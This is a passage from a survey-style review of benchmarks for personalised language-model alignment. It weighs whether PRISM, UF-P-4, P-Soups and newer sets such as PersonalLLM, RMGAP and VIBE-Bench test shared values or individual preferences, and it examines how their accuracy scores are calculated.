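GPT-4o simulated the choices of fifty users for each pair, so researchers can measure how often the simulated users disagree, which the original ratings rarely allow. However, a high score shows that a method can predict GPT-4o's impression of a participant, and provides no direct evidence about the person who wrote the profile.

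Some researchers use the scores without forming pairs. *PEARL* treats PRISM as a bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly picks one of several options and learns only from the reward for the option it picked. This requires numerical ratings, several responses to each prompt, and an identity and a profile for every user. According to *PEARL*, PRISM is the only public dataset with all of these. Bandit results measure the rewards a system collects, so they cannot be compared with accuracies.

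Reusing an existing conversion of PRISM makes results easier to compare. *P-GenRM* (2026), for example, tests its reward model on Ryan and colleagues' version, using three past choices from each user.

The pairs also vary in how personal they are. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind the method, illustrates a preference pair with an example from PRISM in which a participant asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL named Jacob Zuma, who had left office in 2018, and GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer, as almost anyone who knew the facts would.

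### Too little data from each person

The main objection to PRISM as a test of personalisation is that it has many people but few ratings from each. Lee and colleagues count 5.7 conversations per user, and Kim and colleagues report an average of 19.5 examples. The 19.5 matches the number of turns per person, which suggests they counted one pair of responses per turn. Using every possible pair would raise the average to about 44, but most of the extra pairs reuse the same few responses and add less information than their number implies.

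This shortage affects both training and evaluation. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, ordinary reward models trained on a single PRISM user's choices did little better than guessing. The researchers had thousands of labels for each simulated persona, enough to train a separate reward model to judge new responses. They couldn't do this for PRISM's users, so they showed only a few examples of responses personalised for those users. Dong and colleagues also consider PRISM too small to model individual annotators effectively. Methods that pool information across users, such as Lee and colleagues', need less data from each person, but they still have only that person's few choices to test how well the model predicts their preferences.

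The scores are also noisy. They cluster at 1, 50 and 100, and a score of 50 may mean only that the participant didn't move the slider. Kirk and colleagues recommend treating differences of less than 5 to 10 points as ties, and say that asking people to rank the responses as well might have been a better design. Converting every small difference into a preference will produce many labels that the same person might reverse.

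Finally, the responses come from 2023 models such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Developers had already trained most of these models to behave in certain ways, so participants could express preferences only among the behaviours the models offered. The ratings also don't show what participants would think of a new response. To learn that, researchers have to ask them again, as *PRISM-X* did with 530 participants two years later.

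## Do these benchmarks test shared values or personal ones?

Kirk and colleagues built PRISM to record disagreement, and steered most of its conversations towards values and controversy because they expected people and cultures to differ there. Li and colleagues, however, use PRISM as a test of universal values. They inspected its preference pairs by hand and concluded that most reflect mixtures of qualities that nearly everyone wants, such as "more friendly" and "more empathy". If they are right, a high score on PRISM is mainly evidence that a model can recognise a good answer, and little evidence that it can adapt to a particular person.

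Guan and colleagues, whose survey shares three authors with that paper, instead list PRISM under personalised alignment and describe its preference dimensions as "not explicitly defined". The two classifications may be based on different criteria. PRISM does record individual people's ratings, whatever those people had in mind when rating.

The examples Li and colleagues chose are also awkward for their argument. Friendliness is one of the dimensions of P-Soups, which they treat as a test of personal values. Their paper even opens with an example in which a parent seeking advice about a daughter who struggles at school prefers a blunt reply to an empathetic one. The footnote about PRISM doesn't give the number of pairs they inspected or the share that fitted the description, so it is better read as an impression than as a measurement.

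### UF-P-4: the same values in a different order

Li and colleagues put PRISM in the same class as UF-P-4, although UF-P-4 (the "P" stands for "personalized") was also meant to test differing preferences. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) created it in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* as data for a method that infers a user's tastes from a few choices. They started from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses that an AI had scored for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness, and simulated four users who each judge by only one of these attributes.

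Suppose response A scores 5 for helpfulness and 3 for honesty, while response B scores 3 and 5. The helpfulness user picks A and the honesty user picks B. If A had the higher score on all four attributes, every user would pick it. Poddar and colleagues removed such pairs, along with pairs where no user had a preference, so the remaining pairs all involve some disagreement.

In the stance-vector model, the helpfulness user has the vector (1, 0, 0, 0) and the honesty user has (0, 1, 0, 0). None of the four users has a negative entry, so they differ over which good quality matters most, but none wants a less honest or less helpful answer. UF-P-4 can therefore test whether a model works out a person's priorities, but not whether it can serve two people who want opposite things.

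Reversing a user's choices shows the difference between personal and shared values. A P-Soups user who likes concise answers becomes one who likes full answers, while UF-P-4's truthfulness user becomes one who prefers falsehoods. Li and colleagues ran a reversal experiment on P-Soups but left out UF-P-4 and PRISM because they judged that both rest on universal values.

The amount of disagreement in such data also depends on how many users the designers simulate. Poddar and colleagues made a smaller version, UF-P-2, with only the helpfulness and honesty users, and kept only pairs on which the two disagree. A model that predicts the same answer for both users is therefore right half the time. *CoPL* (2025), a later paper that uses the four-user version, points out that some of the four users can agree. If three of them prefer A, a model that predicts A for everyone is right 75% of the time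 without using any information about individual users.

| Accuracy of reward models built on GPT-2 | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, trained on pooled choices | 49.84% | 53.48% |
| Personalised model | 74.75% | 61.49% |

The benefit of personalisation falls from about 25 points to 8, probably because users overlap more and because four kinds of user are harder to tell apart than two.

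### Can ordinary models predict PRISM choices?

If most PRISM pairs reflect shared values, a model with ordinary alignment training should predict fairly well which response users preferred. Li and colleagues tested three such models on 868 PRISM pairs, without training them for personalisation. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 66.86%, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 58.22% and Llama-3-8B-Instruct 44.38%, where guessing would give 50%. Mistral's score is consistent with most pairs reflecting shared values, but Llama's is not.

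These figures are also hard to interpret because the scoring rule compares each model with a reference model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A pair counts as correct if the tested model favours the preferred response over the other more strongly than the reference does. The reference has also had ordinary alignment training, so a model with equally good general judgement could score around 50%. This makes the rule a poor way to measure how well general judgement alone predicts which response is preferred.

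The models' prompts also included the person's other choices, so the scores don't measure how the models perform without information about the user. The models probably made little use of those choices, though. In the reversal experiment on P-Soups, the researchers reversed both the example choices and the target, but the three models changed their ordering in only 5% to 15% of cases.

Li and colleagues obtained clearer evidence by asking larger models to choose between the two responses directly. GPT-4 chose correctly on 83.33% of PRISM pairs but only 48.24% of P-Soups pairs. Reliance on a sound general idea of a good answer would explain this pattern, since such an idea helps when people agree and is useless when their tastes are opposed. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the PRISM prompts included all of a user's other pairs and the P-Soups prompts included only four examples.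 Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct chose correctly on only 40.59% of PRISM pairs and QwQ-32B on 50.53%, which is odd if the better answer is obvious by common standards.

The choice of response pairs matters at least as much as the choice of model. On Ryan and colleagues' filtered version of PRISM, a judge with no information about the user did little better than guessing. Whether PRISM looks like a test of general quality can therefore depend on the version used.

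### What participants said they wanted

PRISM's survey gives some support to both answers. Participants largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness matter, with standard deviations of 14 to 16 points, but they differed more on whether an AI should reflect their own values, where the standard deviation was 26.

Neither result establishes what the preference pairs measure. Like the two users who ask about gene editing, people can agree that helpfulness matters and still disagree about which answer is more helpful. The divided result shows only that people disagree about whether an AI should adapt to their values, not that they hold opposed values or would choose different responses.

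Participants' own words are more informative. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) coded the short instructions that all 1,500 participants wrote for an AI. They recorded which values each text mentioned and whether the participant wanted the value, rejected it or had mixed feelings. Hale had also helped to design PRISM.

| What the AI should be or do | Wanted | Mixed | Rejected |
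|---|---|---|---|
| Be truthful | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Be helpful, friendly and caring | 348 | 8 | 6 |
| Be polite | 331 | 4 | 4 |
| Adapt to the user or the situation | 183 | 3 | 17 |
| Seem human | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Have guardrails | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Take sides or influence users | 12 | 5 | 265 |

Much of this supports Li and colleagues. Almost everyone who mentioned friendliness or politeness wanted it, which also suggests that the unfriendly half of P-Soups represents few real people. Another shared value is that the AI should not push opinions on people, as nearly everyone who raised the subject agreed.

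However, participants disagreed about warmth that made an AI seem human. Some wanted to feel that they were talking to a real person, and a few asked for sympathy even though they knew it would be false. Others wanted the AI to keep its distance, and some worried that it would replace human relationships. A warm, chatty response could therefore please one participant and put off another because it pretends to be a person. Participants also disagreed about guardrails, which some saw as protection from harm and others as censorship.

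Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of participants asked for, but the 49% who did meant different things by it. Some wanted reliable sources or expert consensus. Others wanted all sides of a question so that they could decide for themselves, and some wanted facts even when these were unpopular or offensive. When choosing the more truthful response on a disputed question, someone who trusts expert consensus might pick one that reports it, while someone suspicious of official opinion might pick one that gives more room to dissenters.

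How often this happens is unknown. Most people who asked for truthfulness used only a word such as "factual" or "accurate", so the different definitions come from the minority who elaborated. Some of those definitions are compatible, since one response can cite good sources and present several views. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale show that people define truthfulness differently, but did not test whether people with different definitions choose different responses.

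The counts are also approximate. When a second person independently coded a tenth of the texts, the two coders agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa was 0.49, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance). The texts averaged 40 words and probably record what came to mind first, so the 51% who did not mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted.

People can also share a value and fail to act on it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations and found factual claims in 12, with at least one error in 9 of those. In two cases, the participant chose the response with the most mistakes. A preference label from such a case may reflect a lack of knowledge, and a personalised model trained on it would learn to repeat the error.

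### What participants said about their choices

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) looks more directly at the reasons behind PRISM's ratings. It introduces Re³Culture, a dataset on values in four Asian countries, and also reanalyses PRISM's values-guided and controversy-guided conversations. Participants had written comments after each conversation, and a language model sorted these comments by the reasons given, which could be more than one per comment.

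| Reason | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55.7% |
| Factuality | 29.5% |
| Fluency | 17.4% |
| Diversity | 11.7% |
| Agreement with the person's values | 11.4% |

So even in the conversations most likely to bring out differences in values, people mentioned general quality far more often. This fits the advantage that *PRISM-X*, the later study of PRISM participants, found for training on pooled ratings.

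Yao and colleagues then checked whether values mattered more when the responses differed more in the values they expressed. They measured the distance between the chosen and rejected responses on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, conformity and self-direction, and divided the pairs into four equal groups by distance. The share of comments mentioning values was 5.7% in the closest group, then 15.5%, 13.9% and 10.4% in the groups further apart. Values came up least when the responses were most alike, but the share fell with distance across the other three groups.

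Yao and colleagues conclude that a preference label is an unreliable sign of someone's values. This is a narrower claim than saying that PRISM tests only shared preferences, since a person who calls a response helpful may mean that it suited their own tastes. The comments are also an imperfect record of motives. Kirk and colleagues asked for feedback on the whole conversation, including what an ideal one would have looked like, but didn't ask participants why they chose one response over another. People who chose a response because they agreed with it may have just called it a good answer.

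### Would anyone choose the opposite?

Much of the argument over PRISM is about the names of values, but these are a poor guide to whether a value is shared or personal. A value called "helpful" can be a matter of personal taste, and almost everyone may want some of what is called "friendly". It is more practical to count a pair of responses as testing personal values if some other plausible user would choose the opposite response.

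The word "plausible" excludes people who choose the opposite by accident or because they don't know the facts. The PRISM pair about the president of South Africa, for example, tests knowledge, since people would pick the wrong name only by mistake. But if the pair about God's existence had contrasted "yes" with a neutral account of several beliefs, sensible people could have chosen either reply.

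The limit that Dong and colleagues' majority votes set on personalisation also applies to each pair of responses. If a share m of plausible users would choose the more popular response, and each user chooses consistently, personalisation can raise accuracy by at most 1 − m. This is zero when all users agree and 50 percentage points when they split evenly.

| Benchmark | Would another user choose the opposite? | Best accuracy without knowing the user |
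|---|---|---|
| P-Soups | Yes, because every preference has an opposite | 51–59%, from a majority vote of its simulated users |
| UF-P-4 | Yes, but only a user with different priorities | 50% when users split two and two, 75% when they split three to one |
| PRISM | On some pairs | Unknown |

P-Soups meets the criterion most fully, if its users are plausible. It is easy to believe that some people want short or long answers, but harder to believe that some want unfriendly ones.

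UF-P-4 meets this criterion for single pairs but not for whole users. The honesty user and the helpfulness user choose different responses when the two qualities conflict, and real people may weigh them differently too. But no user has an opposite, so the set cannot show whether a model can reverse a preference. Its users are also extreme. Someone who cared equally about helpfulness and honesty would give responses A and B in the earlier example the same total of 8 and have no reason to prefer either. By this criterion, calling UF-P-4 a test of universal values is only partly right, because it tests how people rank those values.

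We mostly can't answer this question for PRISM with the existing data, because two participants almost never judged the same pair. Evidence from similar prompts does show some real disagreement. Kirk and colleagues found a cluster of conversations about whether God exists among seven religious and seven non-religious people, whose ratings still differed although the prompt was the same. Nobody knows what share of PRISM's pairs resemble this case rather than the one about the president. To find out, researchers would have to show the same pairs to many people.

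### Why one average misleads

PRISM probably contained both kinds of pair from the start, since its participants chose their own subjects and its models varied widely in quality. When a strong model and a weak one answer the same question, most people will probably prefer the strong one's answer, even if the subject is controversial. Personal taste can matter more when both answers are good. A single pair can also involve both quality and taste, as when one response is more accurate but the participant prefers the other's tone.

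Overall accuracy doesn't separate shared preferences from personal ones. For example, a benchmark of 1,000 pairs could include 700 on which everyone agrees and 300 on which users split evenly.

| | 700 shared pairs | 300 personal pairs | All 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 95% | 50% | 81.5% |
| Model Y | 85% | 70% | 80.5% |

Model X has the higher average score, although it does no better than guessing on pairs where people differ. Model Y is the better choice for anyone who wants a model that adapts to its users. The average can also make a large improvement on personal pairs look small. If only a tenth of the pairs were personal, raising accuracy on them from 50% to 70% would raise the average by just 2 points.

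Averages across benchmarks have the same weakness. Li and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 17.06% over ordinary aligned models on four benchmarks, two of which they class as universal. The best of their trained models on each benchmark beats the best ordinary 7- or 8-billion-parameter model by about 4 points on UF-P-4, 10 on PRISM and 32 on P-Soups.

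## Which preferences do newer benchmarks add, and which are still missing?

P-Soups covers only six preferences, and PRISM mixes personal tastes with judgements of quality that most people share. Several benchmarks published since 2025 cover a wider range of preferences and try to exclude general quality from the comparison. They differ most in what determines the correct answer: a simulated user, a real user's choice, a written list of what the user needs, or the wording of the prompt.

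### Users made from reward models

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, simulate users by combining the scores of reward models. They took 10,402 open-ended prompts from existing collections and had eight strong models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, answer each one. They wanted every answer to be good, so that choosing between them would be a matter of taste. Ten existing reward models scored all the answers. A simulated user is a set of ten weights that add up to 1, and the user's score for an answer is the weighted sum of the ten scores. Dong and colleagues compared a version of this dataset with P-Soups.

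An invented example has two poems and only two reward models. The first reward model gives poem A a score of 3 and poem B a score of 1, while the second gives them 0 and 2. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 scores the poems 2.4 and 1.2 and prefers A. A user with the opposite weights scores them 0.6 and 1.8 and prefers B. Each user's score is the dot product from the stance-vector model, with reward models in place of dimensions such as length. This method can represent users' tastes without anyone naming them, but the tastes are then hard to describe.

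The researchers draw each user's weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random numbers that add up to 1. Its parameter, α, controls how evenly the weight spreads over the ten reward models. At the main setting of 0.05, a user's largest weight averages at least 0.7. So a typical user gives most of the weight to one reward model, and a population of 1,000 users has closer to ten basic tastes than to 1,000.

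These users still disagree more than users simulated by the common method of describing a person to a model. Most of them shared a favourite answer on about half of the prompts, compared with close to 90% when a reward model judged on behalf of 1,000 described people.

Disagreement among the simulated users doesn't make them realistic, however. Developers usually train reward models on pooled choices, so two reward models may differ because of their training data or errors rather than because they represent two kinds of person. Zollo and colleagues compared their simulated population with OpinionQA, a set of survey questions with answers from real Americans. The population scored 0.839 for similarity to the US public, where 1 is a perfect match. This was higher than any language model in the original OpinionQA study, but the margin was sometimes tiny for particular groups. For similarity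 to people earning less than $30,000, the simulated users scored 0.838 and ada, an early and weak OpenAI model, scored 0.833. The measure also compares whole populations, so it can't show that any one simulated user holds a combination of opinions that a real person might hold. Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their users are realistic in this way, and offer them as a testbed for methods.

In the main experiment, Llama-3-8B, a small chatbot, saw up to five examples of a new user's past preferences and then answered a new prompt. It did best when the examples contained only answers the user liked. But even disliked answers that the researchers had mislabelled as favourites worked better than no examples. All eight models that wrote the examples were stronger than Llama-3-8B, so part of the gain probably came from imitating better writing. A higher reward on this benchmark therefore doesn't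 always mean better personalisation.

### Real choices, after filtering

Ryan and colleagues paired their filtered version of PRISM with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type any prompt and choose between answers from two unnamed models. They call the combined benchmark PersonalRewardBench, though it appears as PersonaRewardBench in the slides for *P-GenRM*. The Arena data began with 33,000 conversations from 13,383 people, but few of them had made the required five choices. After all the filters, 131 people and 1,338 pairs of answers remained, with a median of seven pairs per person.

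One filter comes close to testing whether another plausible user would choose the opposite response. It used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether two reasonable people could disagree about which answer was better. Its guidelines accept a request for an account of the Onin Rebellion, a fifteenth-century Japanese conflict, because good accounts can differ in depth and focus, but they exclude "What is 2+2?". The filter matched the researchers' own labels 83% of the time, so it probably let through some pairs in which one answer was obviously better.

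Each test item contains some of a person's earlier choices and a later prompt from the same person with two answers. Ryan and colleagues also trained an ordinary reward model on pooled choices from the same two sources, without giving it the user's earlier choices or any other information about the user.

With Llama 3.3 70B as the base, this ordinary model was right on 71.5% of the Arena pairs and 63.5% of the PRISM pairs. The best personalised versions reached 72.2% and 64.0%, differences well within the margin of error. Three earlier methods for personalised reward models did worse than the ordinary one in every comparison, but they had less training data because they could only use data from people with enough recorded choices.

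An untrained judge barely beat guessing on the filtered PRISM pairs, but a model trained on other people's choices predicted many of them. This bears on the dispute over whether PRISM tests shared values, because much of what is predictable in these pairs seems to be shared by users, even if it is only a liking for longer or better-formatted answers.

Later gains are modest. *P-GenRM* reports an average improvement of 2.31% over the previous best results on the benchmark, and about 3% more from scoring each answer several times and adding scores inferred from similar users. For comparison, the reward models that Ryan and colleagues trained have 95% margins of error of about 5 points on Arena and nearly 2 on PRISM.

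### Needs written as a rubric

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) uses rubrics, which are lists of points an answer should cover, to decide which answer suits a user. Its design is very different from that of the similarly named PersonalRewardBench. It starts from LaMP-QA, a collection of questions that people posted, together with each person's earlier posts and a rubric of about five points that reflects what the person wanted to know. The 2,830 questions each come from a different user.

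Gemini-3-Flash wrote two answers to each question. Both prompts included the user's past posts, but one told the model to cover the rubric, which produced the preferred answer, and the other told it to avoid the rubric, which produced the rejected answer. In one item, the user asks "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" The rubric includes communicating with the supervisor and finding a middle ground. The preferred answer recommends talking openly with the supervisor and proposing a different method. The rejected answer suggests moving the research towards more interesting material and never mentions talking to the supervisor.

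The best model tested, also Gemini-3-Flash, was right on 72.4% of pairs about arts and entertainment, 75.9% about lifestyle and 75.5% about society and culture. The models saw only the question and the two answers, with no information about the user, so the scores measure how often general judgement gets these pairs right, not how well a model uses what it knows about a person. Ma and colleagues nevertheless present them as evidence that reward models struggle with personalisation.

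Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics overlap with common sense, so general judgement is enough to meet many of their criteria. For example, the PhD student asked whether to tell the supervisor, and most readers would want an answer.

In the human ratings too, the preferred answers scored higher on general quality, although Ma and colleagues describe the two sets as equal. Five annotators scored the answers from 1 to 5. For covering the rubric, the preferred answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 and the rejected ones 1.4 to 1.5, as intended. But the preferred answers also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points higher for factuality, relevance and helpfulness in every subject area.

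Preferred and rejected answers also differ somewhat in style. After training on part of the benchmark, a simple classifier could tell them apart 61% to 65% of the time using only features such as sentence length, punctuation or the frequency of words like "the". However, when another model reworded every answer, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points, so they didn't necessarily rely on style.

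When Ma and colleagues added the user's past posts to the input, the reward models became less accurate, probably because ordinary reward models are not trained on such material. The team then trained a separate model to predict the rubric from the posts. With the predicted rubric, the reward models recovered the lost accuracy and often exceeded their original score.

Given the true rubric, Gemini-3-Flash was right on 98% to 99% of pairs. This confirms that the pairs fit their rubrics, but the answers were written using those same rubrics, so it doesn't show that the users would have made the same choices.

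Ma and colleagues also tested whether their benchmark predicts how useful a reward model will be in practice. They ranked six reward models by accuracy, then used each one to pick the best of 16 answers and, separately, to train a small language model. The benchmark ranking had a correlation of 0.26 with the results of picking and 0.37 with those of training. For the two halves of PersonalRewardBench, the correlations were at most 0.14.

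The newer benchmark did better in the comparison, but six models are too few to establish that it is better. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The newer benchmark correctly identified the most useful reward model, but the one it placed last came second in both practical tests. Those tests also scored answers on the same rubrics as the newer benchmark, which gave it an advantage.

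### Preferences stated in the prompt

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, May 2026) puts the preference into the request and involves no users. It describes style on five dimensions, each with five levels: formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. The levels of formality, for example, are casual, informal, neutral, formal and highly formal. For each of 1,097 starting prompts, language models write four answers in different styles. Any two of these styles must differ by at least eight steps in total, for example two steps on each of four dimensions.

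A language model then compares the four answers and writes a new prompt for each, so that only that answer would be suitable. In an item about the meaning of "armed robbery", one answer is very formal and terse, and its prompt is a request for a precise legal definition. Another is casual and wordy, and its prompt describes a community safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, to test whether small changes in wording alter a model's ranking.

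Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models. The best result was 69.97% for choosing the right answer from a pair and 49.27% for choosing it out of four, where guessing would give 25%. The second figure is lower partly because the model has to score the right answer above three others instead of one. If a model did this correctly 70% of the time for each pair, and the comparisons were independent, it would score the right answer above all three others only 34% of the time.

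The leading models differed much more in consistency across paraphrases than in accuracy. Qwen3-235B reached 49.27% accuracy when asked to rank all four answers at once, but it gave the same ranking for all three wordings in only 16% of cases. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model trained specifically to give scores, was right 49.16% of the time and consistent in 58% of cases. Consistency matters for a personalised system because people phrase the same wish in different ways.

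RMGAP covers opposed preferences well and, unlike P-Soups, includes intermediate levels. But its prompts describe the situation, so a model doesn't have to learn anything about a person. It tests whether a reward model can apply a preference once the preference is known. A system that did well on RMGAP could still fail to work out that a particular user likes long explanations.

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, which is even further from a test of personalisation. It covers six dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each one, the researchers train a small classifier to predict a response's rating from the reward model's internal representation. The classifiers are meant to help explain the reward model's scores. In one example, a reward model scores a short, accurate answer about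 mitochondria above a long, less accurate one, but the score doesn't show whether accuracy or brevity made the difference.

In terms of the stance-vector model, MRMBench tests whether a reward model has information about the ratings r, not about a user's stances p. On the easier version, with two labels per dimension, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B had the highest average accuracy of the models listed. Its accuracy ranged from 69.9% for coherence to 91.1% for complexity. These figures may be misleading, because five quite different models all scored exactly 90.9% for complexity, which would happen if their classifiers gave almost every response the most common label.

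### Preferences that a history doesn't reveal

Benchmarks that supply a user's history usually assume that the history states the relevant preference or shows it in choices on a similar matter. *VIBE-Bench* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, September 2026) tests cases where the history does neither. Its users are 3,504 personas, each with two to four past chatbot conversations. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini wrote nearly all of this material.

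In the first of two tasks, the conversations contain signs of a personality trait, such as the way a user handles a problem at work. The user then describes an upsetting event, and the model has to respond with a suitable strategy for managing the emotion, such as reappraisal (thinking about the event differently). The user never states a preferred strategy in the earlier conversations. The correct one depends on the trait, according to published correlations between strategies and the Big Five, a standard set of five personality dimensions.

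The test set has 128 personas. Averaged over six models, responses used the correct strategy in 21.5% of cases with no history, 18.4% with the full history, and 24.2% with a summary of it. Fine-tuning on the benchmark's own training data gave 18.0%, also averaged over six models, although the wording of the responses became much closer to the reference answers. When Jiang and colleagues inserted a sentence stating the preferred strategy, the fine-tuned models they tested used it every time. Fine-tuning on worked explanations that named the trait and linked it to a strategy raised accuracy by 44 points.

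These results show that finding a stated preference is much easier than inferring an unstated one. They don't establish whether a personalised model should make this particular inference. The correlations describe populations, and two people with the same trait may want different kinds of support. Jiang and colleagues say that such links could lead to stereotyping, and that models should use them only as weak starting assumptions and never let them override what a user says. A model that offered several strategies or asked the user first could therefore score badly but be better to talk to.

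The second task is less about preferences. A model must judge whether the interests a user mentions match the user's occupation, using a theory that sorts both into six types. Fine-tuned models averaged 84%, compared with 50% for guessing. Fine-tuning can evidently teach some indirect links between a profile and an answer, but the answer here is a classification, not a response that a user would like or dislike.

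### What the labels can establish

Suppose Ruth, who likes full explanations, were a user in several of these benchmarks. A rubric might specify that her answer should explain why a heat pump works less well in cold weather. Anyone could check an answer against the rubric and see why it failed, but the rubric would miss anything nobody thought to write down. A simulator could generate thousands of consistent choices for Ruth, but they would be only as realistic as the formula behind them. Her real choices would reflect tastes she couldn't put into words, but they would be few, and some would be mistakes.

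Human checks measure different things in these benchmarks. For the rubric benchmark, a language-model judge and the human annotators preferred the same answer in 97.5% of pairs. Both could see the rubric, so the figure shows that the rubrics are clear, not that they capture what the users wanted. For RMGAP, two language models reviewed the items, a third settled their disagreements, and people inspected a random 20%. These reviews checked whether prompts fit their answers, but there were no users to consult.

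Three annotators checked whether the intended traits and occupations were visible in VIBE-Bench's conversations. They agreed closely on the eight cases that all three labelled (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect). They did not check whether people with a given trait want the strategy matched to it.

Among the newer labels here, only the filtered Arena and PRISM data come from the people whose preferences they describe. They are therefore the best evidence of what people choose, but they are less useful than the other labels for learning why, because nobody recorded a reason for each choice. A method that did well on both real choices and rubrics would be more convincing than one that did well on either alone.

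### Where coverage is thin

The table compares the newer benchmarks with P-Soups and PRISM. "Opposed directions" means the design includes users who want opposite things, or requests for opposite things. "Shared values" refers to whether differences in general quality can help a model find the right answer.

| Benchmark | Source of users | Named dimensions | Opposed directions | Shared values | Real people | Size |
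|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-Soups | Combinations of written preferences | 3 | Yes | Little role | Only as judges in the original evaluation | 50 prompts; 1,800 pairs in a common reuse |
| PRISM | Paid participants | None for responses | Unknown | Yes, mixed with personal ones | Yes | 1,396 raters, 68,371 rated responses |
| PersonalLLM | Weighted mixes of 10 reward models | None | Not by design | Probably, through the reward models | No | 10,402 prompts with 8 answers each |
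| PersonalRewardBench | Arena visitors and PRISM participants | None | Unknown | Reduced by filters, but still present | Yes | 854 people, 18,043 pairs |
| Personalized RewardBench | People who posted questions | None; about 5 written points per question | No | Some overlap with the rubrics | Questions yes, choices no | 2,830 pairs |
| RMGAP | None; the prompt states the need | 5 | Yes | Mostly excluded | No | 1,097 items, 13,164 prompts |
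| MRMBench | None | 6 | No | Yes, in most dimensions | No individual users | About 1,000 test responses per dimension |
| VIBE-Bench | Personas written by language models | None for preferences; 5 traits and 6 interest types | No | Little role | No | 3,504 personas, 128 for testing |

Benchmarks now cover style and presentation fairly well. The number of preference dimensions in training data is also growing, with 90 in Li and colleagues' AlignX dataset. Moral and political values get much less coverage. Among the benchmarks in the table, only PRISM and its filtered version deliberately include people's choices on such subjects, and neither labels the values that the responses express. Personalized RewardBench includes society and culture questions, but their rubrics list points to cover, as in the PhD example, rather than moral positions.

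*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (November 2026) partly fills this gap. It describes each person by a profile from the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which measures Schwartz's basic values, and adds a dataset of scenarios in which those values conflict. A model must identify which of a person's values matter for the question and respond according to how that person prioritises them.

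Several language models, rather than the people profiled, annotated the scenarios. The approach also treats a person's values as stable across situations and relies on a questionnaire to identify them. Relying on a questionnaire calls for caution, because PRISM participants' survey answers were only weakly linked to their later ratings.

Preferences that change with context or time are largely missing from the benchmarks in the table. *P-GenRM* gives the example of someone who wants brief answers while driving and more expressive ones in casual settings. To test for such changes, researchers need the same person's choices in both situations. Personalized RewardBench has only one question per user, and a simulated user in PersonalLLM keeps the same weights throughout.

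These designs have this limit, but other researchers are working on it. Jiang and colleagues cite benchmarks for long conversation histories and for updating a system's picture of a user, and *PEARL* uses PRISM to study changing preferences.

These benchmarks are also limited by language, since RMGAP and VIBE-Bench are entirely in English and PRISM is almost entirely in English. Translating the prompts wouldn't be enough, because the preferences may differ too. Wording that seems unfriendly or too formal in English may be normal politeness in another language, and Jiang and colleagues note that the links between personality and emotional support may vary across cultures.

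The newer benchmarks also provide little evidence about conflicts between a user's wish and a shared value, because their designers isolated personal taste by removing cases in which one answer was worse by common standards. Zollo and colleagues aimed for answers that didn't vary much in misinformation or toxicity. Ryan and colleagues used a filter that excludes factually wrong answers. Zhou and Li checked that mathematical answers were correct, and used safety prompts that sound dangerous but aren't.

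Those choices are sensible for measuring taste, but they leave out users like the one in the earlier example, who would choose a short false answer over a long true one. Testing such conflicts would require pairs in which the user prefers the answer that is worse by common standards, with labels for both what the user would choose and what the system should do.

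## How is success scored, and what do the scores hide?

Studies of personalised alignment usually report an accuracy, a win rate or both. Accuracy is calculated on existing responses, while a win rate compares new ones that the competing systems write. "Accuracy" can refer to more than one calculation, and many of the P-Soups and PRISM results in earlier sections use the less familiar one.

### Accuracy of a reward model

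The simplest rule applies to reward models. A pair counts as correct if the response that the user chose has the higher reward, R:

R(chosen) > R(rejected)

Accuracy is the share of test pairs that meet this condition. Ma and colleagues require a strictly higher score, so a tie counts as an error. Some of the models they test read both responses and name the better one instead of giving scores. These models can favour a response because of its position, so the researchers shuffle the order.

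This rule tests whether a reward model gives the higher score to the text a user prefers out of two. It ignores the size of the gap, so a model that scores Ruth's favourite answer 0.01 above the other gets the same credit as one that scores it 5 above. It also covers only the texts in the test set, while a developer who uses the reward model for training needs sensible scores for the language model's new outputs, which may be quite different from those texts.

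Even for ordinary reward models, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between their accuracy and the performance of the language models trained with them. Two reward models with similar accuracy can produce language models of different quality.

### Accuracy relative to a reference model

A language model that writes responses doesn't produce a reward score, but it does assign a probability to any text. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or parts of words. Since these products are tiny, researchers use their logarithms, called log-probabilities, which are negative and closer to zero for more probable responses. Longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities, because each extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1.

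Li and colleagues use these probabilities to score AlignXpert, the model they trained on their AlignX dataset. It has two variants. The in-context variant reads the user's persona directly, while the preference-bridged variant reads a list of preferences that another model has inferred from the persona. A pair counts as correct under their "alignment accuracy" if

log π(chosen) − log π(rejected) > log π_ref(chosen) − log π_ref(rejected)

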